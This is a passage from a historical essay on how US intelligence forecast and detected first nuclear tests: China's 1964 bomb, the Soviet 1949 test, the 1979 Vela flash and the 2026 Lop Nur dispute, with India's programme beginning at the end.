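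The case for overcorrection is stronger for estimates of numbers, since analysts overestimated the first Soviet atomic stockpile, the heavy bombers and the ICBMs. But in the mid-1950s they also underestimated Soviet medium bombers and uranium-235 production. Garthoff has a better explanation for the large errors. He argues that analysts leaned towards the worst plausible case because they thought an underestimate could lead to disaster, while an overestimate would only lead to more defence than was needed.

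British analysts, like the Americans, had expected the first Soviet atomic bomb later than it came. *Living in the Shadow* (O'Daly, 2016) found that they nevertheless did not inflate their estimates of Soviet bombers. They were also more accurate than the Americans about ICBMs, working from much the same raw intelligence, though they did poorly on shorter-range missiles. The shock of the 1949 test therefore cannot explain the American errors by itself. It may have strengthened the habit of assuming the worst, but historians would need drafts or minutes in which analysts gave 1949 as their reason for raising a number or bringing a date forward to show that it did.

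## The first Chinese atomic bomb, 1960–1964

China exploded its first atomic bomb at Lop Nur, in its far west, on 16 October 1964. Seven weeks earlier, the American intelligence agencies had judged that the test would not come before 1965. Their July 1963 estimate, which gave late 1964 or 1965 as the likely date, was better, but they had based it on when a plutonium reactor would be ready, and China did not have that reactor. The uranium for the bomb came from an enrichment plant at Lanzhou. American analysts had had photographs of the plant since 1959, but thought it could not make weapons-grade uranium before 1966.

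| Written | Source | Judgement on the first test |
|---|---|---|
| December 1960 | Agreed estimate | Most probably in 1963 |
| April 1962 | Agreed estimate | Possible in early 1963, probably after 1963 |
| December 1962 | Unfinished estimate | Possible in 1963, more likely some years later |
| December 1962 | Air Force dissent | 1963 or 1964 |
| July 1963 | Agreed estimate | Early 1964 at the earliest, more likely late 1964 or 1965 |
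| 26 August 1964 | Agreed estimate | After the end of 1964 |
| 11 September 1964 | Anatoly Dobrynin, Soviet ambassador | Almost any time |
| Mid-September 1964 | John McCone, CIA director | Within 60 days |
| 15 October 1964 | CIA scientific office | Within six to eight months |

### Estimates without a reactor

Mao Zedong ordered a full-scale nuclear programme in January 1955, and the Soviet Union helped with it until the two governments fell out in 1959 and 1960. In December 1960 American analysts guessed that a first Chinese reactor could start in late 1961 and supply plutonium in 1962. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, show that the analysts strongly presumed the first bomb would use plutonium. They had some reason to, since every other nuclear power had started with plutonium and a simple bomb needs considerably less plutonium than enriched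 uranium. China also seemed to be building plants to make uranium metal, which reactors use as fuel but enrichment does not require.

In April 1962 the U.S. Intelligence Community turned this guess into a schedule. The agencies assumed that a metal plant had been producing 30 tons a month since early 1961, a rate they took from early Soviet experience. At that rate China could have filled a 200-ton reactor by about September 1961, run it at full power early in 1962 and had enough plutonium for a test a year later. But nobody had seen a reactor, and recent photographs of suspect areas had shown nothing. In a footnote, the Navy's intelligence chief called the schedule "logical in the abstract" but objected that no reliable estimate was possible yet. His Air Force counterpart thought China was giving the bomb enough priority to test one by 1963.

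Later that year the State Department asked for a new estimate. Burr (2014), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, reports that the drafters had too little evidence to give a confident date and thought a test more likely "some years later" than 1963. The Air Force dissented strongly and predicted 1963 or 1964. The agencies never finished the estimate because they preferred to wait for more evidence.

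The Air Force turned out to be right. Its record on Soviet missiles suggests that it tended to predict early dates for all weapons, and its earlier date of 1963 had been wrong. But it had a good argument. Although China was in an economic crisis and had cut its military budget, the Air Force reasoned that even a poor government can protect the few projects it cares about most. The other agencies had accepted this point in the April estimate but gave it less weight when estimating the date.

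### The Baotou calculation

In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, told McCone that Cuba and the Chinese nuclear programme were the two issues foremost in the president's mind. McCone admitted that the CIA knew very little about the programme for certain. In March a U-2 flown from Taiwan photographed a heavily guarded complex at Baotou, in Inner Mongolia. Analysts took it for a small air-cooled reactor with a plant for separating plutonium, apparently because it looked like a French one.

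The agencies built their next estimate, the CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963), around this supposed reactor. They could not tell whether it was running, but thought it could not have started before early 1962. They then added the time for each later step:

| Step | Time needed | Earliest completion |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the reactor | – | Early 1962 |
| Irradiating the fuel | 12 months | Early 1963 |
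| Cooling the fuel, separating the plutonium and making a device | 9 to 12 months | Late 1963 or early 1964 |

The agencies gave early 1964 as the earliest date, so they used the longer figure for the last step. With the shorter figure, a test was possible in late 1963, and in May an official in the State Department's intelligence bureau had told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that China could test by the end of that year. The document gives early 1962 as the reactor's start, and the dates add up only with that start. Burr's commentary mistakenly gives late 1962.

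The schedule assumed that almost nothing had gone wrong. The agencies wrote that with "even a normal number of difficulties" the test would come in late 1964 or 1965, and later still if the reactor had started late. The day before the agencies approved the estimate, Richard Ewing of the State Department's intelligence bureau noted that it represented "the most optimistic plausible view" of Chinese progress. Most of the agencies' representatives privately expected China to take longer, and an estimate based on that expectation would have been less accurate.

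The complex at Baotou made nuclear fuel components and uranium tetrafluoride, a compound used in producing enriched uranium. The analysts had therefore mistaken part of the enrichment route for the plutonium route. China was building a plutonium reactor at Jiuquan, in the north-west, but it was years from operation.

### Why the analysts discounted Lanzhou

The agencies correctly identified Lanzhou as a gaseous diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by pumping it as a gas through a long series of porous barriers. Each stage raises the share of uranium-235 slightly, so the number of stages limits how far the plant can enrich. Officials at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency calculated that the main building could hold about 1,800 stages, but weapons-grade uranium required 4,000. The CIA also estimated that China would need at least twice the floor area. The plant seemed short of electricity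 too, because the hydroelectric station meant to supply it was unfinished and workers had installed only two of a probable 38 transformers.

From this the agencies concluded that Lanzhou could produce weapons-grade uranium in 1966 at the earliest, and more probably in 1968 or 1969. The plant produced its first satisfactory batch in mid-January 1964, less than six months after they wrote. In 1962 they had given 1965 as the earliest date, so a year of new photographs had made the estimate less accurate. The photographs showed what was missing outside the building, but the analysts had to guess what the machinery inside could do. Taiwan's intelligence services believed the plant was already active in 1963, but nobody in Washington seems to have believed the report.

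The agencies did allow for a surprise. They reasoned that Lanzhou, once complete, would produce far more uranium than Baotou would plutonium, so China must at least have planned other reactors. One of these might already be running, so they could not rule out a first test "at any time". The reasoning was sensible, but it led them to look for a hidden reactor when they already had pictures of Lanzhou, the plant that made the uranium for the first bomb.

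### A test site with nothing to test

Satellite photographs of Lop Nur taken in early August 1964 showed a 325-foot tower inside part of a ring nearly four miles across, with bunkers and positions for instruments. In the CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964), dated 26 August, the agencies said they were convinced that this was a nuclear test site and that it could be ready in about two months, a forecast that was almost exactly right.

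But the analysts also thought China had no material for a bomb. Photographs from September 1963 had shown construction still under way at Baotou, so they now believed the reactor there had started in late 1963 or, more probably, early 1964. They allowed at least 18 months, and more likely two years, from the reactor's start to a device. The earliest date was therefore mid-1965, or early 1966 using the likelier figure at each step. A year before, they had calculated an earliest date of early 1964 based on the same plant. As in the invented case of Norland, a second plant was ahead of the reactor, although this time the analysts knew about it.

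The agencies saw that the evidence conflicted, calling it "incongruous" to prepare a test site so far without a device nearly ready, since technicians would not want to install much of the instrumentation more than a few weeks before a test. A second reactor would explain the conflict. If China had begun building one with Soviet help and started running it in 1962 or 1963, it could have enough plutonium for a device by the end of 1964. The agencies judged a hidden reactor unlikely. They had covered most of the places where other evidence pointed to atomic work, but only about half of those where the geography would suit a reactor.

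China might also have obtained material abroad. The agencies thought the Soviet Union would almost certainly not supply any. Most of what they wrote about other countries is still secret, but Burr and Richelson infer that the agencies had France in mind.

The agencies decided that the test site was simply ahead of the rest of the programme. They reasoned that Chinese programmes had often advanced unevenly, that Lop Nur was remote and hard to supply, and that Chinese leaders would not want problems at the site to delay their first test. Their example of uneven progress was "the incomplete gaseous diffusion plant" at Lanzhou, which had in fact first made weapons-grade uranium seven months earlier. On 19 August, a week before the estimate, Chinese workers had assembled the complete bomb to check its design.

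Even without knowing any of this, the agencies gave too much weight to their failure to find a source of bomb material. As with the German bomb, finding nothing should have lowered the odds of a hidden source only in proportion to how thorough the search was. The tower should then have raised those odds again, because a government with material for a bomb is much more likely to finish a test site than one that must wait another year. The agencies instead explained away the tower because they doubted that China had the material, when it could as easily have led them to question that doubt.

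### How much the hedges were worth

The agencies heavily qualified their August estimate. They wrote that the evidence did not permit "a very confident estimate", that they could not rule out a test before the end of the year, and that one "may occur during this period". They then concluded that, on balance, they believed it would not. A defender could say that they had warned that a test might come before the end of the year, as it did.

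The agencies gave no probability in August 1964, which makes their forecast hard to score. If they meant that a test in 1964 was 40 per cent likely, the Brier penalty is 0.36, somewhat worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 per cent. If they meant 10 per cent, which fits their wording equally well, the penalty is 0.81. Ewing had complained about the same practice a year earlier, over a paragraph on whether Chinese leaders might behave recklessly. He called it a "saving" paragraph, which would let the agencies remind people afterwards that they had warned of something they did not expect. Burr uses the same term for the hedges of August 1964.

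### People who expected the test sooner

Allen Whiting, a China specialist in the State Department's intelligence bureau, thought a test was imminent. He doubted that the Chinese would have put up the tower unless they planned to use it. He also recalled agents' reports that the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, had told the leader of Mali that China would test in October. Whiting gave this account with hindsight, in a 1996 interview, but other evidence broadly supports it. Early in 1964, State Department officials had read CIA reports of Chinese officials saying that the first test would "definitely" come that year. Whiting's bureau nevertheless concurred in the August estimate.

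Two nuclear advisers, Albert and Richard Latter, told Albert Wheelon, who ran the CIA's science directorate, that his analysts were "screwing up" by assuming the first bomb would use plutonium. This was the best criticism of the estimates, because every American estimate of the bomb's date since 1960 had rested on that assumption. Wheelon took the Latters to see McCone.

On 11 September Llewellyn Thompson, a senior American diplomat, asked Dobrynin when the Soviets expected a Chinese test. Dobrynin answered without hesitation that it could come at almost any time. The Soviets had helped plan the Chinese programme, so they had reason to know, but Dobrynin might have been guessing or trying to worry the Americans. On 19 September the CIA's daily bulletin reported the Soviet view and repeated that the weight of American evidence pointed to a test after 1964, unless China had an undiscovered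 reactor. McCone was less cautious than his staff, and that month he told the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, that China would test within 60 days.

On 15 October, the CIA's scientists revised their estimate. They now believed that China could test a bomb at any time and would do so within six to eight months. Flights to and from Lop Nur had resumed in late September after a year's pause, and the site looked ready. The scientists had also re-examined Baotou and found that its electrical circuits were in place by March 1963, so the reactor might have started earlier than they had thought. China tested its bomb on 16 October. The new estimate was closer to the actual date, but it relied on an earlier start for the supposed reactor, and the scientists had not questioned whether the bomb needed one.

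### Uranium-235

American aircraft collected debris from the explosion, and within four days analysis of the debris showed that the bomb had used uranium-235. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, told the cabinet that this had surprised the commission. The use of uranium also meant that China was further ahead than a plutonium test would have implied. The agencies estimated that the supposed reactor could supply only one or two crude bombs a year, whereas a working enrichment plant could support a larger programme.

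The agencies then had to explain where the uranium had come from. In early November the State Department's intelligence bureau was still puzzled, because it did not think Lanzhou had run for long enough, knew of no other Chinese source, and found it hard to imagine that the Soviets had supplied weapons-grade uranium. In December a U-2 with an infrared camera confirmed that Lanzhou was active. Yet in the CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1965), the agencies still thought it most likely that Lanzhou had only partly enriched the uranium and that China had completed the enrichment by electromagnetic separation. In 1963 they had called it "extremely unlikely" that China had another way to produce uranium-235 in quantity. They were now more willing to abandon that judgment than their belief that the Lanzhou building was too small to enrich it fully. In fact Lanzhou had produced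 the weapons-grade uranium itself.

### Plans to attack and an announcement

Even before Baotou was photographed, President Kennedy wanted to stop the Chinese programme. In January 1963 Bundy told McCone that the president regarded a nuclear-armed China as intolerable. The photographs then gave officials a target, and the estimate indicated how soon they would have to act. In July Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. On 31 July, a week after the agencies finished their estimate, a senior Pentagon official asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to plan a conventional air attack on the Chinese plants. In September Kennedy discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, and asked whether aircraft could carry 300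 to 500 men as far as Baotou.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the main case against an attack in April 1964. He argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks. He also thought an attack might miss important plants and would delay China by perhaps four or five years. He was right to doubt the intelligence, although he relied on it himself when he described Lanzhou as "incomplete and possibly incompleteable". That month China made the first nuclear components for its bomb. By then, destroying both Baotou and Lanzhou would probably not have prevented the first test.

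On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's main advisers decided it would be better to let the test happen than to attack without provocation, and the president agreed. They still wanted to approach the Soviets, but on 25 September Dobrynin told Bundy that a Chinese bomb did not matter to either of their countries. The estimated date seems to have had little influence on the decision. The president wanted to avoid a war with China, faced an election within weeks and had no Soviet partner.

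The forecasts were more useful for preparing the public. In 1957 the CIA had largely kept its satellite forecasts from the public, and Sputnik came as a shock. *The Handling of a Possible Chinese Communist Nuclear Test* (Rostow, 1964) shows that this time State Department officials planned a public statement in case China tested on or about 1 October. Whiting leaked the news indirectly to CBS, and on 29 September the department released a statement from Rusk that an explosion "might occur in the near future". The agencies still formally judged that it would come after 1964. Rusk could make the announcement without thinking a test likely, since he would lose little if none came. When the test did come, the reaction abroad was fairly calm except in Taiwan, and Rusk was disappointed that other countries did not condemn China more.

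### Forecasts of what would come next

The agencies expected China's first bomb later than it came, and they also underestimated how quickly China would improve on it. But their forecasts of a Chinese intercontinental missile were too early.

| Weapon | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb for aircraft | About a year after the first test (1963) | May 1965, after seven months |
| Warhead for a missile | Three or four years after the first test (1963) | October 1966, after two years |
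| Hydrogen bomb | Not by the end of the decade (1962); a deliverable one unlikely for several years (1965) | June 1967 |
| Intercontinental missile | By 1975 (Pentagon office, 1964); little chance until after 1970 (1965); possible in early 1972, more likely up to two or three years later (1968) | About 1981 |

The Nautilus Institute's *1965 CINCPAC China Assessment* (2000) records that China dropped its second test device, a usable bomb, from an aircraft. Time's *China Bang No. 7* describes China's hydrogen bomb as already proven by late 1967. In 1962 the Air Force had argued that China could test a hydrogen bomb before 1970, which was again closer than the other agencies' estimates.

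The most alarming missile forecast came nine days before the first test, when staff at the Pentagon's Office of International Security Affairs wrote that China would be able to destroy San Francisco, Chicago, New York and Washington by 1975. The 1965 estimate was much more careful, and its forecast that China had little chance of an intercontinental capability until after 1970 proved correct.

In the CIA's *Communist China's ICBM and Submarine-Launched Ballistic Missile Programs* (1968), the agencies estimated that China could deploy an intercontinental missile in early 1972 at the earliest. They assumed that a launch pad could be ready by early 1969 and that flight tests would take at least three years, about as long as the United States and the Soviet Union had needed for their first intercontinental missiles. They thought a date as late as 1974 or 1975 more likely, because China had few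 trained people and few advanced factories. Even the later dates were six or seven years too early. China first flew the missile, the DF-5, in September 1971, fired it over its full range in May 1980 and deployed it about a year later. The late start of flight tests accounts for two and a half years of the gap between 1972 and 1981, and their length accounts for the rest.

One difficulty, which the agencies had noted in 1962, was that China could not fully test such a missile inside its own borders. The test flight of May 1980 ended in the Pacific. China was also content with a relatively small missile force, as Burr notes, so its leaders may have felt less need to hurry than the Americans and Soviets had. Meanwhile, officials in Washington used the threat they expected in the 1970s to justify building missile defences.

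## Detecting a first test, from the air samples of 1949 to the flash of 1979

China announced its first atomic test on the day it took place, which showed at once that the American estimate of August 1964 was wrong. Uranium-235 in the debris then revealed what kind of bomb it was. The Soviet Union, by contrast, kept its test of August 1949 secret. Analysts cannot check an estimate of when a rival will acquire a weapon until they know that the rival has it, and a government that misses a first test will go on planning as if the weapon did not yet exist. The CIA did this for three weeks in 1949, and might have done so for years if a few American weather aircraft had not been carrying paper filters that collected debris from the test.

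A rival's own statements are a poor substitute for detection. Burr writes that after President Truman revealed the test, the Soviets did not acknowledge it and tried to suggest that they had had the bomb since 1947. Anyone who believed them would have overstated the error in the American estimate by two years.

### How the Americans found the first Soviet test

In 1947 Lewis Strauss, a financier who sat on the Atomic Energy Commission, asked who was watching for Soviet tests. According to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, nobody was doing so. The CIA's predecessor considered three methods: measuring ground tremors, listening for the sound of the explosion and collecting radioactive debris from the air. None was ready, and the agency's director thought a working system would take two years. That September Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, gave the job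 to the Air Force.

Robert Oppenheimer thought the debris from a bomb exploded high in the air would form particles too few and too small to catch. He called the chance of collecting any from a thousand miles away "very remote". Frederick Henriques, the chief scientist of Tracerlab, a small instrument company, disagreed. In March 1948 he calculated that the vaporised bomb would condense into larger particles. American tests in the Pacific that spring proved him right when filters caught usable debris thousands of miles away. The seismic and acoustic results were disappointing.

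The armed forces' research board approved regular flights in October 1948, according to Physics Today (1996), and by April 1949 aircraft were flying daily from Alaska towards the North Pole and Japan. This was an interim network, as the Air Force did not yet have a system that combined debris collection with seismic and acoustic methods. The network had been running for less than five months when the Soviets tested their bomb, so a test a year earlier could easily have escaped notice.

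On 3 September 1949 a weather aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska exposed a filter for several hours at 18,000 feet. The filter's radioactivity, measured on the ground, was 85 counts a minute, above the alarm threshold of 50, according to Northrup and Rock. It was the network's 112th alarm, and natural causes had explained the previous 111. Further flights collected stronger samples, which the Air Force sent to Tracerlab's laboratory in California.

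The chemists had to show that the material came from a bomb and not from a reactor accident. Fission produces many radioactive isotopes in known proportions, and each decays at its own rate. If one has a half-life of 3 days and another a half-life of 12, then after 12 days a sixteenth of the first and half of the second remain, so the ratio between them has fallen to an eighth. A chemist who measures the ratio can work out when both were made. All the isotopes from an explosion form at the same moment, so every pair gives the same date, whereas a reactor makes them over weeks or months, so different pairs give different dates.

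Tracerlab's dates agreed, and Invention & Technology reports that the company placed the explosion within an hour of the true time, while the Navy and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory could place it only within a few weeks. That precision was probably partly luck, because the Air Force's report of 19 September gave a range of 27 to 30 August. The debris also showed that the Soviets had used plutonium, and its quantity suggested a yield of about 20 kilotons (equivalent to 20,000 tons of TNT).

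The Navy also found fission products in rainwater collected in Alaska and Washington, and weather forecasters traced the contaminated air back to Soviet territory. The Americans warned Britain that the air mass would pass north of Scotland, and British aircraft collected their own samples. Britain's next routine flight was not due until 14 September and might have missed the air mass.

### Who believed it, and when

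On 9 September, CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter gave Truman a cautious report of abnormal radioactivity over the northern Pacific. His first hypothesis was an atomic explosion in Asia, according to History News Network's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test*. A senior Los Alamos scientist later recalled that by 14 September, 95 per cent of the experts studying the data were convinced that it was a bomb.

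Senior officials took longer to persuade. According to HistoryCentral, Truman was very sceptical that the Soviets could already have a bomb. The government asked a panel under Vannevar Bush, the wartime head of research, to check the evidence. Its members included Oppenheimer, who had called the method hopeless. The panel reported on 20 September that the Soviets had exploded a bomb.

The CIA's estimating office issued its last forecast of a first Soviet bomb in mid-1953 that same day, eleven days after the agency's director had told the president that an atomic explosion might have occurred. Secrecy about the detection system probably kept the news from the estimators, so for those eleven days the failure was one of communication within the government.

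### What each method can miss

| Method | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Waves through the ground | Bursts high in the air, and small or muffled explosions underground |
| Infrasound | Very low sound in the air | Deep underground explosions, and signals lost in wind noise |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the ocean | Most explosions on land or high above the water |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and gases | Explosions that leak nothing, and debris that rain removes or wind carries elsewhere |
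| Satellite light sensors | The flash of a fireball | Anything underground |

The methods work best in combination. An earth tremor can be timed and located within minutes but may have a natural cause. Debris can prove that a nuclear reaction took place, but it arrives days later, if at all, and gives only a rough location. In 1949 the Americans used debris to estimate when the test had taken place, then rechecked their sound recordings and found weak signals at two stations. These signals eventually helped them locate the test to within 100 miles and time it to within 10 minutes.

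A treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States and the Soviet Union then moved their tests underground, which made aircraft filters less useful for detecting them and seismology more useful. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions and sends out strong compressional waves, while an earthquake usually produces more shear waves, which move the ground from side to side. The difference is clear for large events that many stations record, but much less clear for a faint event recorded at only one.

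None of these methods gives warning of a test. In 1998, for example, the United States could record India's explosions but had missed the preparations.

### The flash of 22 September 1979

The United States built the Vela satellites to watch for nuclear explosions above ground. Early on 22 September 1979, two light sensors on Vela 6911, which was ten years old, recorded a double flash over the far southern Atlantic or Indian Ocean. If the flash came from a bomb, it was a small one of perhaps two or three kilotons.

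A nuclear explosion in the air flashes twice because of its shock wave. The fireball is brilliant for about a thousandth of a second. The shock wave then heats the surrounding air until it is opaque, and this shell hides the hotter gas inside. As the shell expands and cools, light escapes again, producing a second flash that lasts much longer. Lightning does not produce this pattern, and Vela satellites had recorded it 41 times before the 1979 flash, each time from a nuclear test.

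The supporting evidence was much weaker. Other instruments on the satellite that might have confirmed an explosion were not working. Air Force planes searched for debris and found none. Scientists in New Zealand reported fallout in rainwater but then withdrew the claim. A radio telescope in Puerto Rico recorded a disturbance travelling through the upper atmosphere, which could have come from an explosion or from ordinary causes. The Naval Research Laboratory found underwater sounds that it traced to near the Prince Edward Islands, south-east of Africa, but its full report is still secret.

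Burr and Cohen (2016) report in *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* that a CIA-sponsored panel of scientists studied the signal in October 1979 and found it consistent with a nuclear explosion. The White House then appointed its own panel under Jack Ruina, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In May 1980 that panel concluded that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion, though it could not rule one out.

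The panel's best argument was that the ratio between the two sensors' readings during the second pulse differed from the ratio in earlier tests. A distant flash should affect both sensors in the same way, so the mismatch suggested a source close to the satellite, where each sensor would have a different view of it. The panel proposed that a small meteoroid had struck the satellite and thrown off debris, which reflected sunlight into the sensors.

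Many government specialists disagreed with the panel, including scientists at Los Alamos and the Naval Research Laboratory and analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency. The National Security Archive's *The Vela Incident* (2006) collects documents showing how widespread the disagreement was. Critics noted that an Israeli test would have been awkward for President Jimmy Carter in an election year. That was a good reason to check the panel's work, but it does not explain the mismatch between the sensors.

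Wilson Center Digital Archive's *US Interagency Intelligence Memorandum, 'The 22 September 1979 Event'* (1979) is often cited as evidence of a nuclear explosion, and a summary of it says it concluded that the flash was one. But according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's fuller description of what appears to be the same study, it assumed a nuclear explosion from the start, at the National Security Council's request, and its task was to work out who might have been responsible. The memorandum is therefore not independent evidence that there was a bomb.

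### Later analyses

In *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, Wright and De Geer (2017) re-examined the light signal using declassified documents and newer research on dust striking spacecraft. They concluded that it was consistent with a nuclear explosion. According to Space.com's *The Vela Incident*, they also objected that the Ruina panel had never supplied a model of how a meteoroid could produce such a signal.

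In a second paper, published in 2018, De Geer and Wright examined iodine-131, a fission product that researchers had found in the thyroid glands of some Australian sheep slaughtered after the flash. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so it could not have come from tests many months earlier. They argued that the sheep could have grazed under fallout from an explosion in the southern Indian Ocean, and that the underwater sounds fitted the same place and time. The iodine is the most interesting of the later evidence because it does not depend on the satellite. But only some of the sheep had it, and the original sound recordings are not public.

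The disagreement over the light signal is about which of two unlikely events is the more probable cause. If, to use invented figures, there was a 5 per cent chance of a secret atmospheric test during the satellites' years of service and a 1 per cent chance of a meteoroid producing a convincing double flash, the signal alone favours a test by five to one. But if a real explosion would produce the sensor mismatch only one time in ten, while a meteoroid would nearly always produce it, the odds become two to one for the meteoroid. The mismatch is strong evidence against a test only if real explosions rarely produce it, and the ageing of the sensors makes it hard to know how rarely they do. With the iodine and the underwater sounds included, a nuclear test now seems more likely, but the evidence is much weaker than what the Americans had in 1949.

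### Israel, South Africa or neither

Israel is the leading suspect. American analysts had concluded in 1974 that it already had nuclear weapons, and a remote ocean would have been a sensible place to hide a small test. In February 1980 Carter wrote in his diary that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had tested a bomb in the ocean near southern Africa. Burr and Cohen discuss the possibility that South Africa helped. Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval officer who had spied for the Soviet Union, later said it was a joint test, but he had only heard this unofficially. Nobody has produced an order, a ship's log or a participant's account that settles the matter.

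South Africa was the nearest suspect with a nuclear programme, and in 1977 the Soviet Union and the United States had discovered that it was preparing a test site in the Kalahari desert. But according to the history that emerged after South Africa gave up its weapons, it did not have enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb until late 1979, at or after the time of the flash. The government also said in 1993 that it had built six bombs and tested none. It could have lied about a test, but inspectors who examined its records found no sign of one, and with barely enough uranium for one bomb, South Africa had a strong reason not to use it up.

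The interagency study also considered a test by India or Pakistan, and one by the Soviet Union in breach of its treaty obligations, a possibility the Defense Intelligence Agency had suggested. These countries had other places to test, and no public evidence connects any of them with the flash.

The scoring of forecasts depends heavily on which of these explanations is right. A South African test would move that country's arrival date to September 1979 and show that its later declaration was false. An Israeli test would change much less, because Israel had acquired its first weapons years before. If 1979 were used as Israel's arrival date, a correct forecast of its first bomb would look much too early.

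### Today's network and the dispute over Lop Nur

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. The organisation set up to monitor it, the CTBTO (2026), has 307 of a planned 337 facilities in operation. They use seismic, hydroacoustic, infrasound and radionuclide methods, and the network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. The first Soviet test was roughly 40 times as powerful, so a country would find it hard to hide a first test of that size today. It could still set off a much smaller explosion, or build a bomb without testing it.

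In February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly exploding a nuclear device on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nur, the site of its first test. China called the charge groundless and accused Washington of inventing an excuse to resume its own tests. President Donald Trump had said in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries.

The signal was very faint. American officials gave it a magnitude of 2.75, while ten Chinese tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (RCTWG, 2026). The new event was 2.15 units below the smallest of those tests, which means its ground motion was about 140 times weaker.

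The CTBTO first said that its stations had recorded nothing consistent with a nuclear test, then specified that they had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, too weak for it to determine the cause. An explosion and the later collapse of its underground cavity can produce such a pair, as Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) explains, but so can earthquakes. The positions the CTBTO published do not fit an explosion and a collapse very well, because they are about 60 kilometres apart and JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) puts them more than 100 kilometres from the test site. But the positions of such weak events can be badly wrong, so the distances count against the accusation without refuting it.

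The best public evidence for the American claim comes from NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation. It found that the compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, as they often are in explosions. But the signal was weak and came from a single station, and a NORSAR seismologist told NPR that the event could still have been natural (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026).

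Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, compared the network's recordings with the patterns of known earthquakes and explosions nearby to find events that routine processing had missed. Kitov knew only the reported date of the alleged test, so the search covered three days. It found 30 possible events, 12 of them on 22 June. Most came at times of day that suggested mining or other industry. The alleged test, at 09:18 Greenwich time, falls within those hours, so it could instead have been an ordinary chemical explosion. The only event in the CTBTO's reviewed list for that day came 80 minutes later and was too strong to be the alleged test. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* places what seems to be the same event about 200 kilometres from the site.

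American officials say that China muffled the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies that put the greatest recorded reduction in seismic signal at a factor of 70, in salt. Its estimate for hard rock like that at Lop Nur was only 20 to 40, which would make a 300-tonne explosion look like one of about 8 to 15 tonnes. That is far below the network's general threshold, but two American weapons experts cited by Liang think it may be possible to detect explosions of a few tonnes at old test sites, where earlier recordings are available for comparison.

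Even good comparisons may not settle whether an event was a nuclear test. *Reexamination confirming additional seismic evidence* uses this method on an event of 12 May 2010 near North Korea's test site. It locates the event within two kilometres of the country's 2009 test and attributes it to a small nuclear explosion, but other seismologists have judged it an earthquake.

Inspectors could look for radioactive traces and fresh digging at Lop Nur, but only once the treaty is in force, and nine countries that must ratify it first have not done so. Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, said in October that nobody had independently confirmed the American accusations against China, or similar ones against Russia (*The CTBT at 30*, 2026). A week and a half earlier, American scientists had set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada to get better at detecting decoupled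 tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

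## India, Pakistan and the Khan network, 1964–2004

India exploded its first nuclear device on 18 May 1974 and tested again on 11 and 13 May 1998. American intelligence gave no warning of the tests in either year, although in the 1960s it had expected India to have a bomb years earlier than it did. From 1974 to 1978 American and Indian analysts watched Pakistan's attempts to get plutonium, while a Pakistani metallurgist, Abdul Qadeer Khan, used plans stolen in the Netherlands to start enriching uranium. Pakistan had enough material for a bomb by 1983. Khan's network later sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

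### An Indian bomb expected too early

On 21 October 1964, five days after China's first nuclear test, the American agencies judged the chances "better than even" that India would decide to build nuclear weapons within a few years. They knew that India had the means to do so, with a Canadian-supplied reactor and a new plutonium separation plant at Trombay, in Bombay.

The evidence of India's intent was thin and mixed. Three days after the estimate, the CIA's clandestine service reported that the Indian government did not plan to build a bomb. The same day, Homi Bhabha, the head of India's atomic programme, argued on the radio that atomic weapons were a cheap deterrent against a stronger state. The prime minister, Lal Bahadur Shastri, opposed building them. The agencies expected the Chinese test to increase the pressure for a bomb. In January 1966 they again thought India would probably start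 a weapons programme within several years. A month later a State Department planning paper, quoted by Varadarajan (2008), named India and Israel as countries where the problem was "reaching acute proportions".

The analysts' estimated dates were too early for an Indian device and much too early for Indian weapons. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the Trombay plant produced so little plutonium that India did not have enough for one device until about 1969. India seems to have begun concentrated work on a device in 1972 and did not make a basic decision to produce weapons until the 1980s.

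The 1964 estimate contained the opposite mistake about Israel. The agencies thought Israeli leaders had probably not yet decided to develop nuclear weapons, but they had made the basic decisions in 1962 (Burr 2012, *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's*). Israel had two weapons by June 1967. The agencies believed Israel had no plant to separate plutonium, and they could see that India had one. They seem to have judged each government's intentions partly by what it had built.

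### The test of May 1974

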